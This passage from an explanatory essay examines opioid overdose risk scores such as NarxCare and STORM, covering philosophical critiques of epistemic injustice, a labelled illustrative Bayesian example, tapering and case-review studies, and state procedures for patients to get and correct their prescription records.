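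Pozzi explains the privilege by comparing the score with a doctor's reading of a CT scan. The doctor's training and experience give patients good reason to defer to her. Pozzi argues that nothing comparable justifies deferring to NarxCare. Its developers choose the inputs, weights and thresholds, and these choices determine in practice who looks like a probable addict, even if the result differs from the medical definition of addiction. A doctor who learns something relevant from the patient cannot enter it to change the score.

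Pozzi supports her claim that communication suffers with interviews with clinicians who hid their database checks from patients or used the results to confront them. She lists disadvantages for patients ranging from stigma to untreated pain. Her main example is Kathryn, who worked out a likely reason for her high score, but knowing this did not change the score.

Pozzi calls this process "automated hermeneutical appropriation". It occurs when software fixes the meaning of terms such as "addiction" without human oversight and doctors can do little to protect their patients from the result. Fricker suggested that an especially attentive listener could partly make up for hermeneutical injustice. Pozzi replies that attentiveness is not enough if the doctor also depends on the score. She thinks doctors are wronged too, because they take the blame for decisions they cannot make independently of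 the system.

In her paper on testimonial injustice, Pozzi argues that clinicians now use opioid risk scores as markers of trustworthiness. Philosophers use this term for the signs of reliability people look for when they cannot check what a stranger tells them. Being a gentleman was one such sign in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that a high risk score has the opposite effect and makes a patient less believable. Daniel Wolfe describes a similar effect as "algorithmic alchemy", in which the score becomes more "real" to a health system than anything the patient says.

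Pozzi gives two reasons why a score is a bad marker. First, it rests on correlations across a population, and a doctor is not entitled to apply these to one person without considering her circumstances. Second, the damage it does is harder to undo than the damage done by one doctor's prejudice. A fair-minded colleague can overrule a prejudiced doctor, but if both of them rely on the same score, the patient has no one to appeal to, which Pozzi calls a "contestability vacuum".

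### Which injustice fits

The argument about testimony fits Kathryn's case better than the argument about concepts. Her doctors could already understand that a woman might collect pills for her dogs, but they needed to ask her, and then to believe her or call the vet.

NarxCare's scores measure only drug exposure and resemblance to people who died, so they also do not define addiction. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), a review of this field, describes Pozzi as claiming that the algorithm sets the meaning of "addiction" without human intervention. In Kathryn's case, however, a hospital employee supplied that meaning by misreading high scores as a sign that she needed help with something other than pain. Labels such as "narcotic score" make that mistake more likely, but a doctor who knows what the number measures can avoid it.

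Milano and Prunkl (2024) make a better case for hermeneutical injustice in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*. They argue that profiling isolates people from one another and so deprives them of what they need to interpret their own experience, an effect they call epistemic fragmentation. Each patient sees only her own refusal, which she may put down to a rude doctor or to something she said. Kathryn thought of her dogs' prescriptions only after reading posts by other pain patients.

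Fricker holds that only members of the marginalized group can suffer this kind of injustice, but *Whose hermeneutical marginalization* disputes this. The question matters for patients like Kathryn, who are not addicted but face other people's ideas about those who are.

Much of what Kathryn lacked was information. She didn't know that a score existed, what had gone into it or who could change it. In her 2017 chapter, Fricker also accepts that people can suffer a distributive epistemic injustice when they get less than their fair share of goods such as information or expert advice. That description fits the facts at least as well, and it doesn't depend on a theory about the meaning of addiction.

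### Objections and replies

Some of Pozzi's facts are doubtful. She takes her list of inputs from Oliva, including criminal history and sexual trauma, and concludes that women will by default have higher scores than men. The company denies using such data, and its published inputs support the denial. In the newer version of the Overdose Risk Score, being male raises the score, so her conclusion about women is probably backward for that score. Her point about complicated illnesses still holds, because the number of prescribers still affects Narx Scores.

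Some of Pozzi's evidence also concerns prescription records rather than scores. The clinicians who described hiding or confronting were talking about PDMP reports, as were those in a study by Leichtling and colleagues that she also cites. Clinicians in that study said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. That is troubling for people with chronic pain, whose word may be their only evidence. But the clinicians could have reacted the same way without a score.

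Another objection is that NarxCare's formulas, as the company describes them, are simple enough that anyone who had the missing details could work out a score with a calculator. Pozzi treats NarxCare as an example of machine learning too complex for a person to follow, but acknowledges that the company's secrecy adds to the problem. Pozzi argues that, whatever the cause, patients don't know how their scores are calculated.

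She is right about the effect on patients, but the remedy depends on the cause. Publishing the mathematics would help very little if it were beyond human understanding, but a company can publish coefficients, and a state can appoint someone to hear complaints. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (2024) takes the argument in this direction and proposes that opaque institutions can themselves create new testimonial injustices.

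Doctors also disbelieved patients long before NarxCare. Pozzi cites research showing that people often underestimate women's pain and that false beliefs about black patients' ability to endure pain lead to undertreatment. Gillett objects, in a 2023 commentary quoted in Pozzi's published reply, that Pozzi's argument risks making ordinary practice look free of such injustice, when in psychiatry it is "far from a utopia". Pozzi answers that she never meant to idealize doctors. She thinks scores make matters worse because they spread the same errors widely and leave clinicians few independent grounds for believing the patient.

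Her reply does not rule out that a score sometimes corrects prejudice. A doctor who suspects a black patient of doctor shopping may change his mind when her score is low. But a low score is only relevant to suspicions about where she gets her drugs, so it cannot correct a doctor who underestimates her pain. Nobody has published the Overdose Risk Score's accuracy by race, so whether scoring reduces prejudice overall is unknown.

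Nguyen, another commentator, argues that Pozzi neglects automation bias. Pozzi replies that the bias is only part of the problem, because even a skeptical doctor would find it very hard to go against the score. She overstates the law when she writes that it requires doctors to follow the system's recommendations. State mandates generally require them only to consult the database, so they can still disagree with a score. Fear of investigation better explains why doctors find this hard to do.

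Pozzi's reply also creates a difficulty for her own label. If an unprejudiced doctor trusts a wrong score, he has made what Fricker calls an innocent error. If he believes the patient but is afraid to act, he has not misjudged her credibility. Pozzi could answer that the injustice is structural, an idea Fricker accepts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson imagines a court that never updates its list of expert witnesses, so the same white men keep testifying and nobody asks anyone else. But Fricker adds that purely structural cases involve people whom nobody asks. Once someone speaks, the question is whether the hearer is prejudiced.

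Because opioid patients usually do speak, Pozzi's charge is most convincing when a clinician believes that people with high scores are addicts and that addicts lie, which is a prejudice against a stigmatized group. In other cases, the patient may have suffered a serious harm that is not testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it. She is still entitled to have a wrong record corrected, whatever her doctor thought.

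*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), which deals mainly with online platforms, treats epistemic injustice as a measurable shortage of "epistemic goods" that an algorithm causes or worsens. In 2007 Fricker rejected treating credibility as a good to be distributed, because it is not scarce and a hearer should follow the evidence. For opioid scoring, the practical advantage of measurement is that an auditor could count how often clinicians reject explanations that turn out to be true, without having to prove what any of them believed.

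The remaining objection is that some patients lie. Pozzi says in a note that a doctor may disregard what a patient says if there are valid reasons to distrust her. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* makes the related point that doctors could not diagnose anyone without reliable generalizations about patients. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, accept that psychiatrists must normally treat patients as trustworthy but are skeptical of most charges that psychiatry is epistemically unjust. *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* discusses "believe patients" as a corrective for groups whose word clinicians too often discount. Such a corrective can give way to good evidence of deception. These works leave open whether a high score is good evidence, a question that some arithmetic helps to answer.

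### Combining the score with what the patient says

Fricker doubts that there is any precise science of credibility. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how different statements from a patient should affect a doctor's estimate.

Suppose 1,000 patients take prescribed opioids, and 100 of them misuse the drugs while 900 don't. In both groups, one patient in five attends a clinic with rotating staff. Patients there see so many prescribers that 90 percent of them have high scores, whether or not they misuse opioids. At other clinics, half the patients who misuse opioids have high scores, as do 10 percent of those who don't.

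| Invented example | Misuse opioids | Do not misuse opioids | Share who misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All with a high score | 58 | 234 | 20% |
| High score, clinic with rotating staff | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| High score, other clinics | 40 | 72 | 36% |

A doctor who knows only that a patient has a high score should put the chance of misuse at 20 percent, twice the starting figure.

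Suppose the patient then says that she takes her tablets exactly as prescribed. If everyone who does not misuse opioids would say this, and so would half of those who do, her statement is weak evidence in her favor. Among patients with high scores, 29 who misuse opioids and 234 who do not would say it, so the chance of misuse falls to 11 percent (29 of 263). The doctor still gives the score as much weight as before, but now considers her statement alongside it.

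Suppose the patient instead explains her record by saying that she attends the clinic with rotating staff, and a phone call confirms it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the doctor multiplies the odds of misuse by the likelihood ratio of a high score, which has to be the ratio for patients at that clinic. There, high scores are equally common among patients who misuse opioids and patients who don't, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of misuse returns to 10 percent, where it was before the doctor saw the score. Her explanation removes the high score as a reason to suspect misuse, but it doesn't show that she takes her medicine properly.

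If she both attends that clinic and says that she takes her tablets as prescribed, the chance of misuse falls to about 5 percent (9 of 171), below the starting figure. This assumes that patients at the clinic are as likely to lie about their tablets as patients elsewhere.

The calculation makes Pozzi's complaint about applying population figures to individuals more precise. Doctors cannot avoid such figures, but they can use the ones for the right population. Once a doctor knows about the rotating staff, the 20 percent figure for all patients with high scores no longer applies to this patient.

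### If nobody can check the explanation

Suppose the doctor cannot reach the clinic. All 180 high-scoring patients who really go there will give the explanation. Suppose 10 of the 40 high-scoring patients who misuse opioids and go elsewhere falsely give it too. Of the 190 patients who give the explanation, 28 misuse opioids, or 15 percent. The explanation is still useful evidence, even though the doctor knows that some patients lie.

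If all 40 told the lie, 58 of the 220 people who gave the explanation (26 percent) would be misusing opioids, and hearing it should make the doctor more suspicious than the score alone did. So an unchecked explanation can count against the patient if the lie is common enough, and honest patients gain the most when someone makes the phone call to check it.

### Counting the score twice

In this example, a high score makes a patient's explanation about the clinic more likely to be true, because high scores are more common at the clinic with rotating staff. Its patients make up 20 percent of all patients but 62 percent of those with high scores (180 of 292). A doctor would therefore be mistaken to treat the score as a reason to disbelieve her, on the grounds that she is probably misusing opioids and that people who misuse opioids lie.

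A doctor can reasonably consider that patients with high scores may be less honest. The 15 percent estimate for an unchecked explanation already includes this, since it counts people who misuse opioids and lie about the clinic. It is a mistake to dismiss the patient's explanation because of her score and then read the score as if she had never given one. If the doctor assumes that she goes to another clinic, he will put the chance of misuse at 36 percent, more than double the correct figure.

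He may then treat the supposed lie as new evidence. In these invented numbers, only people who misuse opioids lie about the clinic, so if he were sure that she lied, he would be sure that she misuses opioids. He would have gone from 20 percent to certainty without learning anything except the score. If he writes in her chart that she was dishonest, the next doctor may take his note as independent confirmation.

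To avoid circular reasoning, the doctor needs a reason independent of the score to doubt the patient's explanation. For example, the clinic might have no record of her, or the prescriptions might come from five different towns.

### What an explanation leaves in place

A patient's explanation usually accounts for only part of a score. If the patient in Bamboo Health's worked example sees all her prescribers at one clinic, her doctor should treat her roughly as he would a patient with a score of 402 instead of 632, because her explanation accounts for the number of prescribers but not the amount of opioid.

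How much a patient's account should count also depends on what the doctor is worried about. A cancer patient may have a good reason for seeing five specialists, which answers the suspicion of doctor shopping but does not make a large dose safer. A doctor can believe everything she says and still want her to keep naloxone at home.

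## What errors cost patients, and what case reviews change

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault told a nurse practitioner at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, that she was in severe pain. She was waiting for an MRI before a hip replacement. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she remembers him replying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

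Amirault has sciatica, degenerative disc disease and avascular necrosis, a condition in which poor blood supply damages bone. Percocet gives her some relief. Clinicians had refused her Percocet before, but she says none of them mentioned a score. She found others posting about NarxCare in a Facebook group for people with chronic pain, and came to believe that her surgeries and many doctors had counted against her.

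The formula makes that plausible, but KFF Health News gives only Amirault's side of the conversation and does not report her score or the prescriptions behind it. As with Kathryn, even an accurate score would have been a poor reason to refuse outright in a hospital, which could have treated Amirault's pain that day without having to send her home with more tablets.

### What can follow a refusal

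A single refusal may leave a patient in pain for some hours. If she is physically dependent on opioids, losing her supply also brings on withdrawal. She may lose her doctor as well. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has warned that prescription monitoring data have led clinicians to dismiss patients from their practices, which can leave pain untreated. In its prescribing guideline, the CDC (2022) adds that patients are more likely to have their care terminated after their doses are reduced. Once her care ends, a patient has no clinician to notice if she is depressed, in withdrawal or misusing drugs.

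Some patients buy opioids illegally after losing a prescription, according to Bev Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, an advocacy group for people with chronic pain. She told KFF Health News that some patients describe having to choose between suicide and the streets. An advocacy group hears mostly from people who have had trouble, so her account cannot show how often this happens.

NarxCare would not detect a patient's switch from prescribed opioids to street fentanyl. Her Narx Scores would fall as her old prescriptions dropped out of the two-year window, even though fentanyl of unknown strength put her in much more danger than before. A clinician who saw the lower scores might conclude that refusing to prescribe had worked.

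### When doses come down

Some doctors respond to a worrying record by reducing the dose, known as tapering. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied 113,618 patients who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year. *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021), from the researchers' university, UC Davis Health, reports that overdose events were 68 percent more frequent after tapering than among patients whose doses stayed the same. Mental health crises, such as hospital visits for depression or suicide attempts, were about twice as frequent. The abstract in Physician's Weekly reports 4.3 extra crises per 100 patients followed for a year, and links faster reductions to higher rates of both overdoses and crises.

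The overdose figure also includes hospital visits for alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, and withdrawal is an expected result of cutting a dose. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) separated overdose from withdrawal in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*. They compared rates in 19,377 of the tapered patients before the taper with rates in the same patients one to two years after it began. The combined rate rose by 57 percent and the rate of overdose alone by 40 percent, from 2.0 to 2.8 a year per 100 patients before adjustment, although the researchers had expected both to fall.

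Overdoses nearly doubled among patients whose final dose was about the same as before the taper, but did not rise among those who had stopped opioids completely. If a lower dose were itself the cause, we would expect the opposite. Unstable dosing could explain the result, since patients lose tolerance during a taper and may then take more than their bodies can handle. Another problem in the patient's life, such as a relapse into drinking, could also have led to both the taper and the overdose. Fenton and colleagues could not rule this out, because insurance claims do not record why a dose changed.

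Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tried to remove that problem by excluding people whose records showed signs of misuse. Among 199,836 people on stable doses of at least 50 MME, 1.10 percent of those who tapered had an opioid overdose or a suicidal crisis over about ten months, compared with 0.96 percent of those who did not, a difference of roughly one extra event for every 670 tapers. The gap was wider at 200 MME or more (1.64 against 1.25 percent), and there was no sign of an increase below 90 MME.

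Larochelle and colleagues excluded patients with more than three prescribers in six months or repeated early refills. Those patients are among the most likely to have a high Narx Score, so the study provides limited evidence about high scores.

Tapering has also been associated with fewer overdoses. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, followed 12,866 Kaiser Permanente members in Southern California who had recently begun long-term, high-dose treatment. Those who started to taper within three months had about half the overdose risk of those who did not. Only 75 people overdosed, so the estimate is imprecise. The result may also depend on the setting, because these patients had not spent years on high doses and Kaiser had a program to support safe dose reduction.

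In *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality*, Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) found that rapid tapering among people aged 65 and over was associated with 26 percent lower odds of overdose but 28 percent higher odds of death from any cause. Part of the increase in deaths may reflect patients who stopped filling prescriptions because they were dying. The researchers assigned a dose of zero to anyone who filled no opioid prescription in the last 30 days of follow-up, so a woman who spent her final month in the hospital could be counted as if her doctor had stopped her opioids.

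A National Academies committee considered running its own study of tapering and death in veterans but decided against it. *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) explains that doctors often taper because of problems that shorten life, and that the records rarely capture these problems. The largest study the committee reviewed, of 207,204 veterans, linked large dose reductions to a 23 percent higher risk of death but found no increase with small ones. The committee warned that such results vary a good deal between reasonable methods.

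None of these researchers knew whether a risk score had prompted a taper. The studies are still a good reason not to assume that cutting the dose is the cautious choice for a patient who has taken a high dose for years. A rapid cut without close follow-up looks especially risky.

### The people a score misses

A patient whose risk score is too low may miss the chance to be treated for addiction. Medical records can also omit the disorder, so that everyone who relies on them misses it. VA OIG's *Review of Clinical Care Transition from the Department of Defense* (2023), by the Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general, examined service members with opioid use disorder as they moved from military to veterans' health care. VFW's *VA Lacks Sufficient Opioid Addiction Treatment* (2023), from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, reports the figures. The military had identified the disorder in 1,783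 people who then left the service. Forty-five of them died, 20 from opioid-related causes. Of the survivors, 1,362 (78 percent) had no such diagnosis in their veterans' health records.

STORM counts a substance use disorder as a risk factor only if the disorder appears in those records, so a veteran with a missing diagnosis would tend to score too low. The published figures do not show that a better record would have saved any of the 20.

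A falsely reassuring score may also make a doctor more willing to raise a dose. Yang and colleagues found that older patients whose doses had recently gone up had about twice the odds of overdose. Worsening illness may explain some of that increase, but the higher dose probably contributes too.

### How likely harm must be before refusing makes sense

Since both kinds of error can kill, a clinician needs some way to weigh them. Suppose she is deciding whether to withhold opioids from every patient with a certain flag. Let p be the share of them who would otherwise come to harm. Let A be the harm averted, on average, by refusing one of these patients, and let D be the harm done by refusing someone who would have been fine. Withholding does more good than harm only if

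p × A > (1 − p) × D

which rearranges to

p > D ÷ (A + D)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If A and D are equal, the clinician should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. If A is nine times D, the threshold is 10 percent.

Of the patients the Epic score flagged, 6.9 percent had an event within a year. Out of 1,000 flagged patients, then, 69 could benefit from a refusal and 931 could only be harmed by it. For refusals to do more good than harm overall, the average benefit to the 69 (A) must be more than 13 times the average harm to the 931 (D), since 931 ÷ 69 = 13.5.

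A measures the harm that a refusal prevents, which may be far less than the harm of an overdose. So the flag may not justify refusing, even though a death is surely more than 13 times as bad as a refused prescription. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overdose is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If refusing prevents one overdose in five, A is 20 times D, the threshold is just under 5 percent, and the flag justifies refusing. If refusing prevents one in ten, A is 10 times D, the threshold rises to 9 percent, and the flag doesn't justify refusing. If refusing drives enough patients to street fentanyl, A is negative and no score can justify refusing.

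A more accurate score would not be enough to decide whether to refuse a prescription. The clinician also has to know how refusing affects the patient, and studies of tapering disagree about that. The Epic figure also counts new diagnoses of opioid use disorder, and withholding a prescription does not cure someone who already has the disorder.

Each possible response has its own threshold. D is tiny for offering naloxone and large for abruptly stopping a high dose, so the same flag can justify the first but not the second.

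### Who pays and who sets the threshold

The patient bears nearly all of D: the pain, the withdrawal, and the search for another doctor. The clinician who refused her may never learn what happened next. But if he prescribes and she overdoses, he may face an investigation and lose his license. A frightened doctor who puts the harm to himself into the formula, instead of the harm to her, will get a threshold close to zero and refuse almost anyone with a flag.

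Some of the harm falls on other people. If a patient passes her tablets to her brother, he may be the one who dies, so A should include harm to him. This is a legitimate reason for a doctor to consider more than the patient's interests.

Epic chose the cut-off for its flag. Bamboo Health advises against refusing on a score alone, which in practice leaves each doctor or pharmacist to decide what score is too high. Amirault could not have known what score the nurse practitioner would have accepted. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) set explicit cut-offs for STORM, and patients above them were to get a case review instead of an automatic refusal. During a trial, the VHA lowered the cut-off to a predicted risk of 6.09 percent. A similar share of the patients Epic flagged, 6.9 percent, had an event, although the two tools predict different things.

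### A trial of mandatory case reviews

STORM has been tested in a large randomized trial, which is rare for an opioid risk score. In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centers to review every patient on opioids whose predicted risk of an overdose or suicide-related event within a year exceeded 16.56 percent, roughly the top 1 percent. According to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), teams of clinicians, including specialists in pain and behavioral health, carry out the reviews. They consider the patient's risks and prescriptions and what else might make treatment safer.

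In *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, Strombotne, Legler and colleagues tested what happened when the mandate widened to the top 5 percent. All 140 centers began under the narrow rule. Half, chosen at random, switched to the wider one in February 2019, and the rest switched in August. This stepped-wedge design let the researchers compare centers that had switched with centers that had not, and compare each center's results before and after its switch.

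The trial followed 44,042 patients, all with risks between the two cut-offs, for up to 127 days each. The main outcomes were nine kinds of serious adverse event, including overdoses, falls, accidents and suicide-related events. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds under the wider mandate.

| Outcome | Narrow mandate (32,197 patients) | Wider mandate (11,845 patients) | Adjusted result |
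| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documented case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds ratio 5.1 |
| Safety measures per patient | 2.65 | 2.99 | 0.5 more |
| Any serious adverse event | About 12% | About 12% | Odds ratio 0.995 |
| Opioid overdose | 1.02% | 1.01% | Odds ratio 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.81–1.73) |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds ratio 0.78 (0.65–0.94) |

The wider mandate produced many more reviews, but seven in ten eligible patients still had none on record. Patients also received slightly more safety measures, such as naloxone kits, drug screens and suicide safety plans. The researchers detected no change in serious adverse events, the outcome they had set out to measure.

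The lower odds of death are the trial's most striking result, but they warrant more caution than the paper's conclusion shows. Strombotne and colleagues added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun. The raw death rates were almost the same, and the reduction appeared only after statistical adjustment. Some adjustment is essential because patients under the wider mandate came later and death rates may change over time, but it makes the result depend on whether the statistical model is right.

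The researchers had a sensible reason for looking at deaths, since VHA records capture every death but miss overdoses treated elsewhere. Reviewed patients might also visit the VHA more often, so more of their falls and overdoses would be recorded, which could hide a real improvement in safety.

A rough calculation, not part of the trial, raises another doubt. An odds ratio of 0.78 means about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but only about 26 more patients per 100 had a review. If the reviews alone prevented those deaths, they must have prevented around four-fifths of the deaths expected among these 26 patients, assuming they were at average risk. It seems unlikely that a team meeting about a patient's medicines could have so large an effect. Perhaps staff changed care after seeing the "very high" risk label on the dashboard, without a formal review, or teams reviewed the patients most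 likely to die. Chance or the statistical model may also have exaggerated the effect.

### Long-term users and newly diagnosed patients

Two later analyses of the same trial suggest opposite conclusions. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,685 high-risk patients on long-term opioids, of whom 29.1 percent stopped taking opioids and 9.5 percent died. Under the wider mandate, the chance of stopping was 11.2 percentage points lower and the chance of dying was 3.3 points lower.

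A risk flag therefore did not have to end in a refusal. More patients in this group kept their medicine, though many critics of risk scores would expect a "very high" label to make doctors stop it. A team that includes a pain specialist may find other ways to reduce the danger, and a doctor may feel safer continuing a prescription when colleagues have shared the decision. Li and colleagues did not establish that continued treatment kept people alive.

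Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, a physician's commentary, describes the other analysis, in which Auty and colleagues studied 28,251 veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. About 1.4 percent died within 90 days. The odds of death were 1.74 times as high at centers under the wider mandate (95% confidence interval 1.06–2.87), or very roughly 2 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

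The researchers then looked at patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none in the 90 days after it. In that group, the odds of death under the wider mandate were 5.87 times as high. They had not planned this comparison, and the confidence interval runs from 1.85 to 18.58, so the true effect could be far smaller. Some patients may also have died before they could fill another prescription. That would happen under either mandate, so it does not account for the difference, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret.

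Both analyses could be right, because they concern different patients. A long-term user whose team keeps her prescription going avoids withdrawal. Another patient may lose her prescription because of a new diagnosis and get no buprenorphine in its place. Rastegar suggests that rapid tapering and too few resources for these patients could explain the deaths. A center with many more reviews to complete may also have had less time for newly diagnosed patients, and someone whose opioids had stopped might no longer have qualified for a review.

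The analysis of newly diagnosed patients is also a less direct test of case reviews. Auty and colleagues grouped patients by the mandate in force where they were diagnosed, whether or not anyone had reviewed their cases. The diagnosis also came after randomization, so if the wider mandate led doctors to diagnose different people, perhaps sicker ones, the two groups were no longer alike and some of the extra deaths would have happened anyway. A similar problem could affect the analysis of long-term users if the mandate changed who stayed on opioids long enough to be included, though that seems less likely to explain such a large difference in stopping.

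Requiring reviews of high-risk patients may help those on stable long-term treatment, but it may endanger newly diagnosed patients if their opioids are stopped without treatment to replace them. Both possibilities need a trial designed to test them.

### What the trial did not record about patients

The trial's measures do not show whether anyone listened to patients during the reviews. The mandate required teams to examine risks, prescriptions and safety measures, all of which they could do from the chart. Some of the safety measures, such as a psychosocial assessment or informed consent for opioids, involve talking to the patient, but the researchers measured only whether these took place, not whether anything the patient said changed the team's view of her risk.

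*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes a companion study of why some centers completed more reviews than others. Half the centers had received notices warning that they would get extra support and oversight if they completed too few. The notices gave staff a reason to complete reviews, but not necessarily to do them well.

The trial's outcomes also did not include pain, sleep or the ability to work. A patient who lost her medicine, survived and spent four months in bed would count the same as one whose pain was under control. Every center had STORM throughout, so the trial compared more reviews with fewer, not care with the score against care without it. It excluded patients above the 16.56 percent cut-off, who always qualified for review. Its results apply even less to a pharmacist who sees a Narx Score and has no team to consult.

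### Who bears more of the errors

The same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans*, a 2023 study, examined 84,473 veterans whose STORM risk scores were just below the 6.09 percent cut-off. At similar scores, Black veterans were less likely than white veterans to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian veterans were also less likely to die.

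Age explained some of the difference in deaths. Among veterans under 65, only Hispanic veterans had clearly lower odds of dying than white veterans, according to The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model*, a summary by the research center behind the study. White veterans more often get care outside the VHA, so its records probably miss more of their overdoses and suicide-related events, and the real gap in those events may be wider than the measured one.

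If STORM overstates Black veterans' risk relative to white veterans' risk, who is harmed depends on what follows a flag. White veterans are more likely to miss out than Black veterans with the same true risk if a flag leads to a helpful review, but if it leads to a refusal, Black veterans are more likely to lose treatment they could safely have had.

Actual dose cuts do not follow one simple pattern by race. After Oregon's Medicaid program introduced a new back pain policy, 83 percent of 4,643 patients on long-term opioids had their doses reduced and 14 percent stopped, according to *Chronic Opioid Use After Implementation of Oregon's Medicaid Back Pain Policy*. Black patients had half the odds of stopping. This does not mean they received better pain care overall, because the study included only people whose doctors had already agreed to long-term opioids.

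In the insurance data from Larochelle and colleagues, by contrast, tapering was slightly more common among Black patients. Calculated from their published counts, the rates were 11.9 percent of treatment episodes for Black patients and 10.9 percent for white patients, and 11.7 percent for women and 10.4 percent for men. These differences are small and unadjusted, some patients may have asked for the taper, and a difference in treatment does not prove error. Nobody has published the Overdose Risk Score's error rates for men and women.

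Illness makes a larger difference. In Oregon, patients with a substance use disorder had 1.9 times the odds of stopping opioids, and patients with a mental health diagnosis had 1.3 times the odds. The study's interpretation is that doctors were concentrating on patients at higher risk of overdose. Doctors may have intended that, but these patients could also be in the most danger if a prescription ends and no other treatment begins.

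People in severe pain face a similar problem. In the Kroger pharmacy study by Cochran and colleagues, the patients whose narcotic scores were too high had more disability and worse pain than the others. A wrongful refusal is therefore likely to do more harm, D, to wrongly flagged patients than to the average person with an opioid prescription. For someone waiting for a new hip, as Amirault was, the chance of harm from opioids would have to be higher than usual before a refusal made sense.

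## How a patient can challenge a score in practice

Many patients learn they have a score only when someone refuses them medicine because of it, as Elizabeth Amirault did. To challenge the score, a patient has to get a copy of her prescription record, find the entry that raised the score and have a pharmacy correct it. The software then has to recalculate the score, and a clinician has to agree to reconsider. No single person or agency controls all these steps.

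### Learning that there is a score

According to Buonora et al. (2023), clinicians may see Narx Scores without looking for them, for example next to a patient's height, weight and allergies. Patients cannot open NarxCare, so they depend on someone telling them about their scores.

In 2018 Ryan Ward, an advocate for people recovering from addiction, tried to fill a buprenorphine prescription in Florida after his usual pharmacy stopped carrying the drug. Wired reports that six pharmacies turned him away and that he could not work out why. He told a seventh pharmacist what had happened and showed her his LinkedIn page, which described his work. She checked the database and found that he had an extremely high Overdose Risk Score. She filled the prescription anyway, because she saw no sense in refusing someone a medicine that prevents overdoses.

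Bamboo Health's *NarxCare and Patients* suggests that patients in this position ask the clinician which PDMP information caused concern. This is more useful than asking for the score. According to NarxCare's help page, different prescription patterns can produce the same score, and only the prescriptions show which pattern a patient has.

### Getting a copy of the record

Access to the record depends on the state. Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Patient Rights*, a patient who sends in a form and a copy of her photo ID can get her record free. She can also find out who has looked at it, which may help her work out which pharmacy checked it before refusing her. Staff respond within 10 business days.

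Ohio requires patients to collect the report in person in Columbus and advises them to make an appointment first. According to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the board will not mail the report or give it to anyone else on the patient's behalf. A patient in severe pain in Cleveland would have to travel more than 100 miles each way. Her doctor may discuss the contents with her, but the board says clinicians should not give the report itself to anyone outside their office.

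Indiana does not give patients accounts for its database, INSPECT. INSPECT's *FAQs* explain that a patient can see her report if a practitioner has put it in her medical file.

Michigan, where Kathryn lives, is stricter still. The state's database law, the Michigan Legislature's *333.7333a Electronic monitoring system; definitions*, lists who may receive the data, including clinicians, licensing boards, drug enforcement officers and insurers, but not patients. No one who receives a report identifying a patient may pass it on without a court order. Bamboo Health's advice to ask the state for a copy may therefore not help patients in Michigan.

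In the resolution *Sharing MAPS Reports with Patients*, Courts (2019) asked the Michigan State Medical Society to work to change the law that barred doctors from putting the report in the medical record or giving patients a copy. The society approved the resolution, which also called for teaching physicians about the restriction so they would not break the law by accident. The restriction was still in force in October 2025.

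### Finding the wrong entry

Some errors are easy to recognize on a printed record. INSPECT gives as examples a prescription listed under the wrong prescriber, a misspelled name or wrong birth date, and a prescription the pharmacy returned to stock. In the last case, the record shows medicine the patient never took home.

Other entries belong to a different person. Ohio's database does not collect Social Security or driver's license numbers, so the software matches prescriptions to people by details such as name, birth date and address. It can confuse twins, or a father and son with the same name. About 3 percent of the time, the software finds prescriptions that seem to be the patient's but may not be, and staff review the report before releasing it. Some of those prescriptions do belong to the patient, and the software may miss other mix-ups, so the 3 percent figure is not an error rate.

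Adam Bruggeman, an orthopedic surgeon who advises the Texas pharmacy board on its database, warned the Texas Medical Association that the record of a woman about to have surgery could include the prescriptions of another woman with the same name and birthday. He has come across several matching problems and reported them to the board.

The Ohio board will separate two people's merged records, but it prefers to hear about the problem from a prescriber or pharmacy, "not the patient". It cannot separate records that come from other states. The Florida Department of Health (2025) tells clinicians to disregard entries that are not their patient's and report them for review. Bamboo Health matches people to prescriptions in the same way throughout NarxCare, so a wrong entry probably affects the patient's scores too, and a doctor who disregards the entry cannot remove it from the scores.

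### Getting the pharmacy to correct it

The pharmacy that reported a prescription usually has to correct any error in the record, even if the patient complains to the state. The table compares the published procedures in three states.

| | Oregon | Ohio | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
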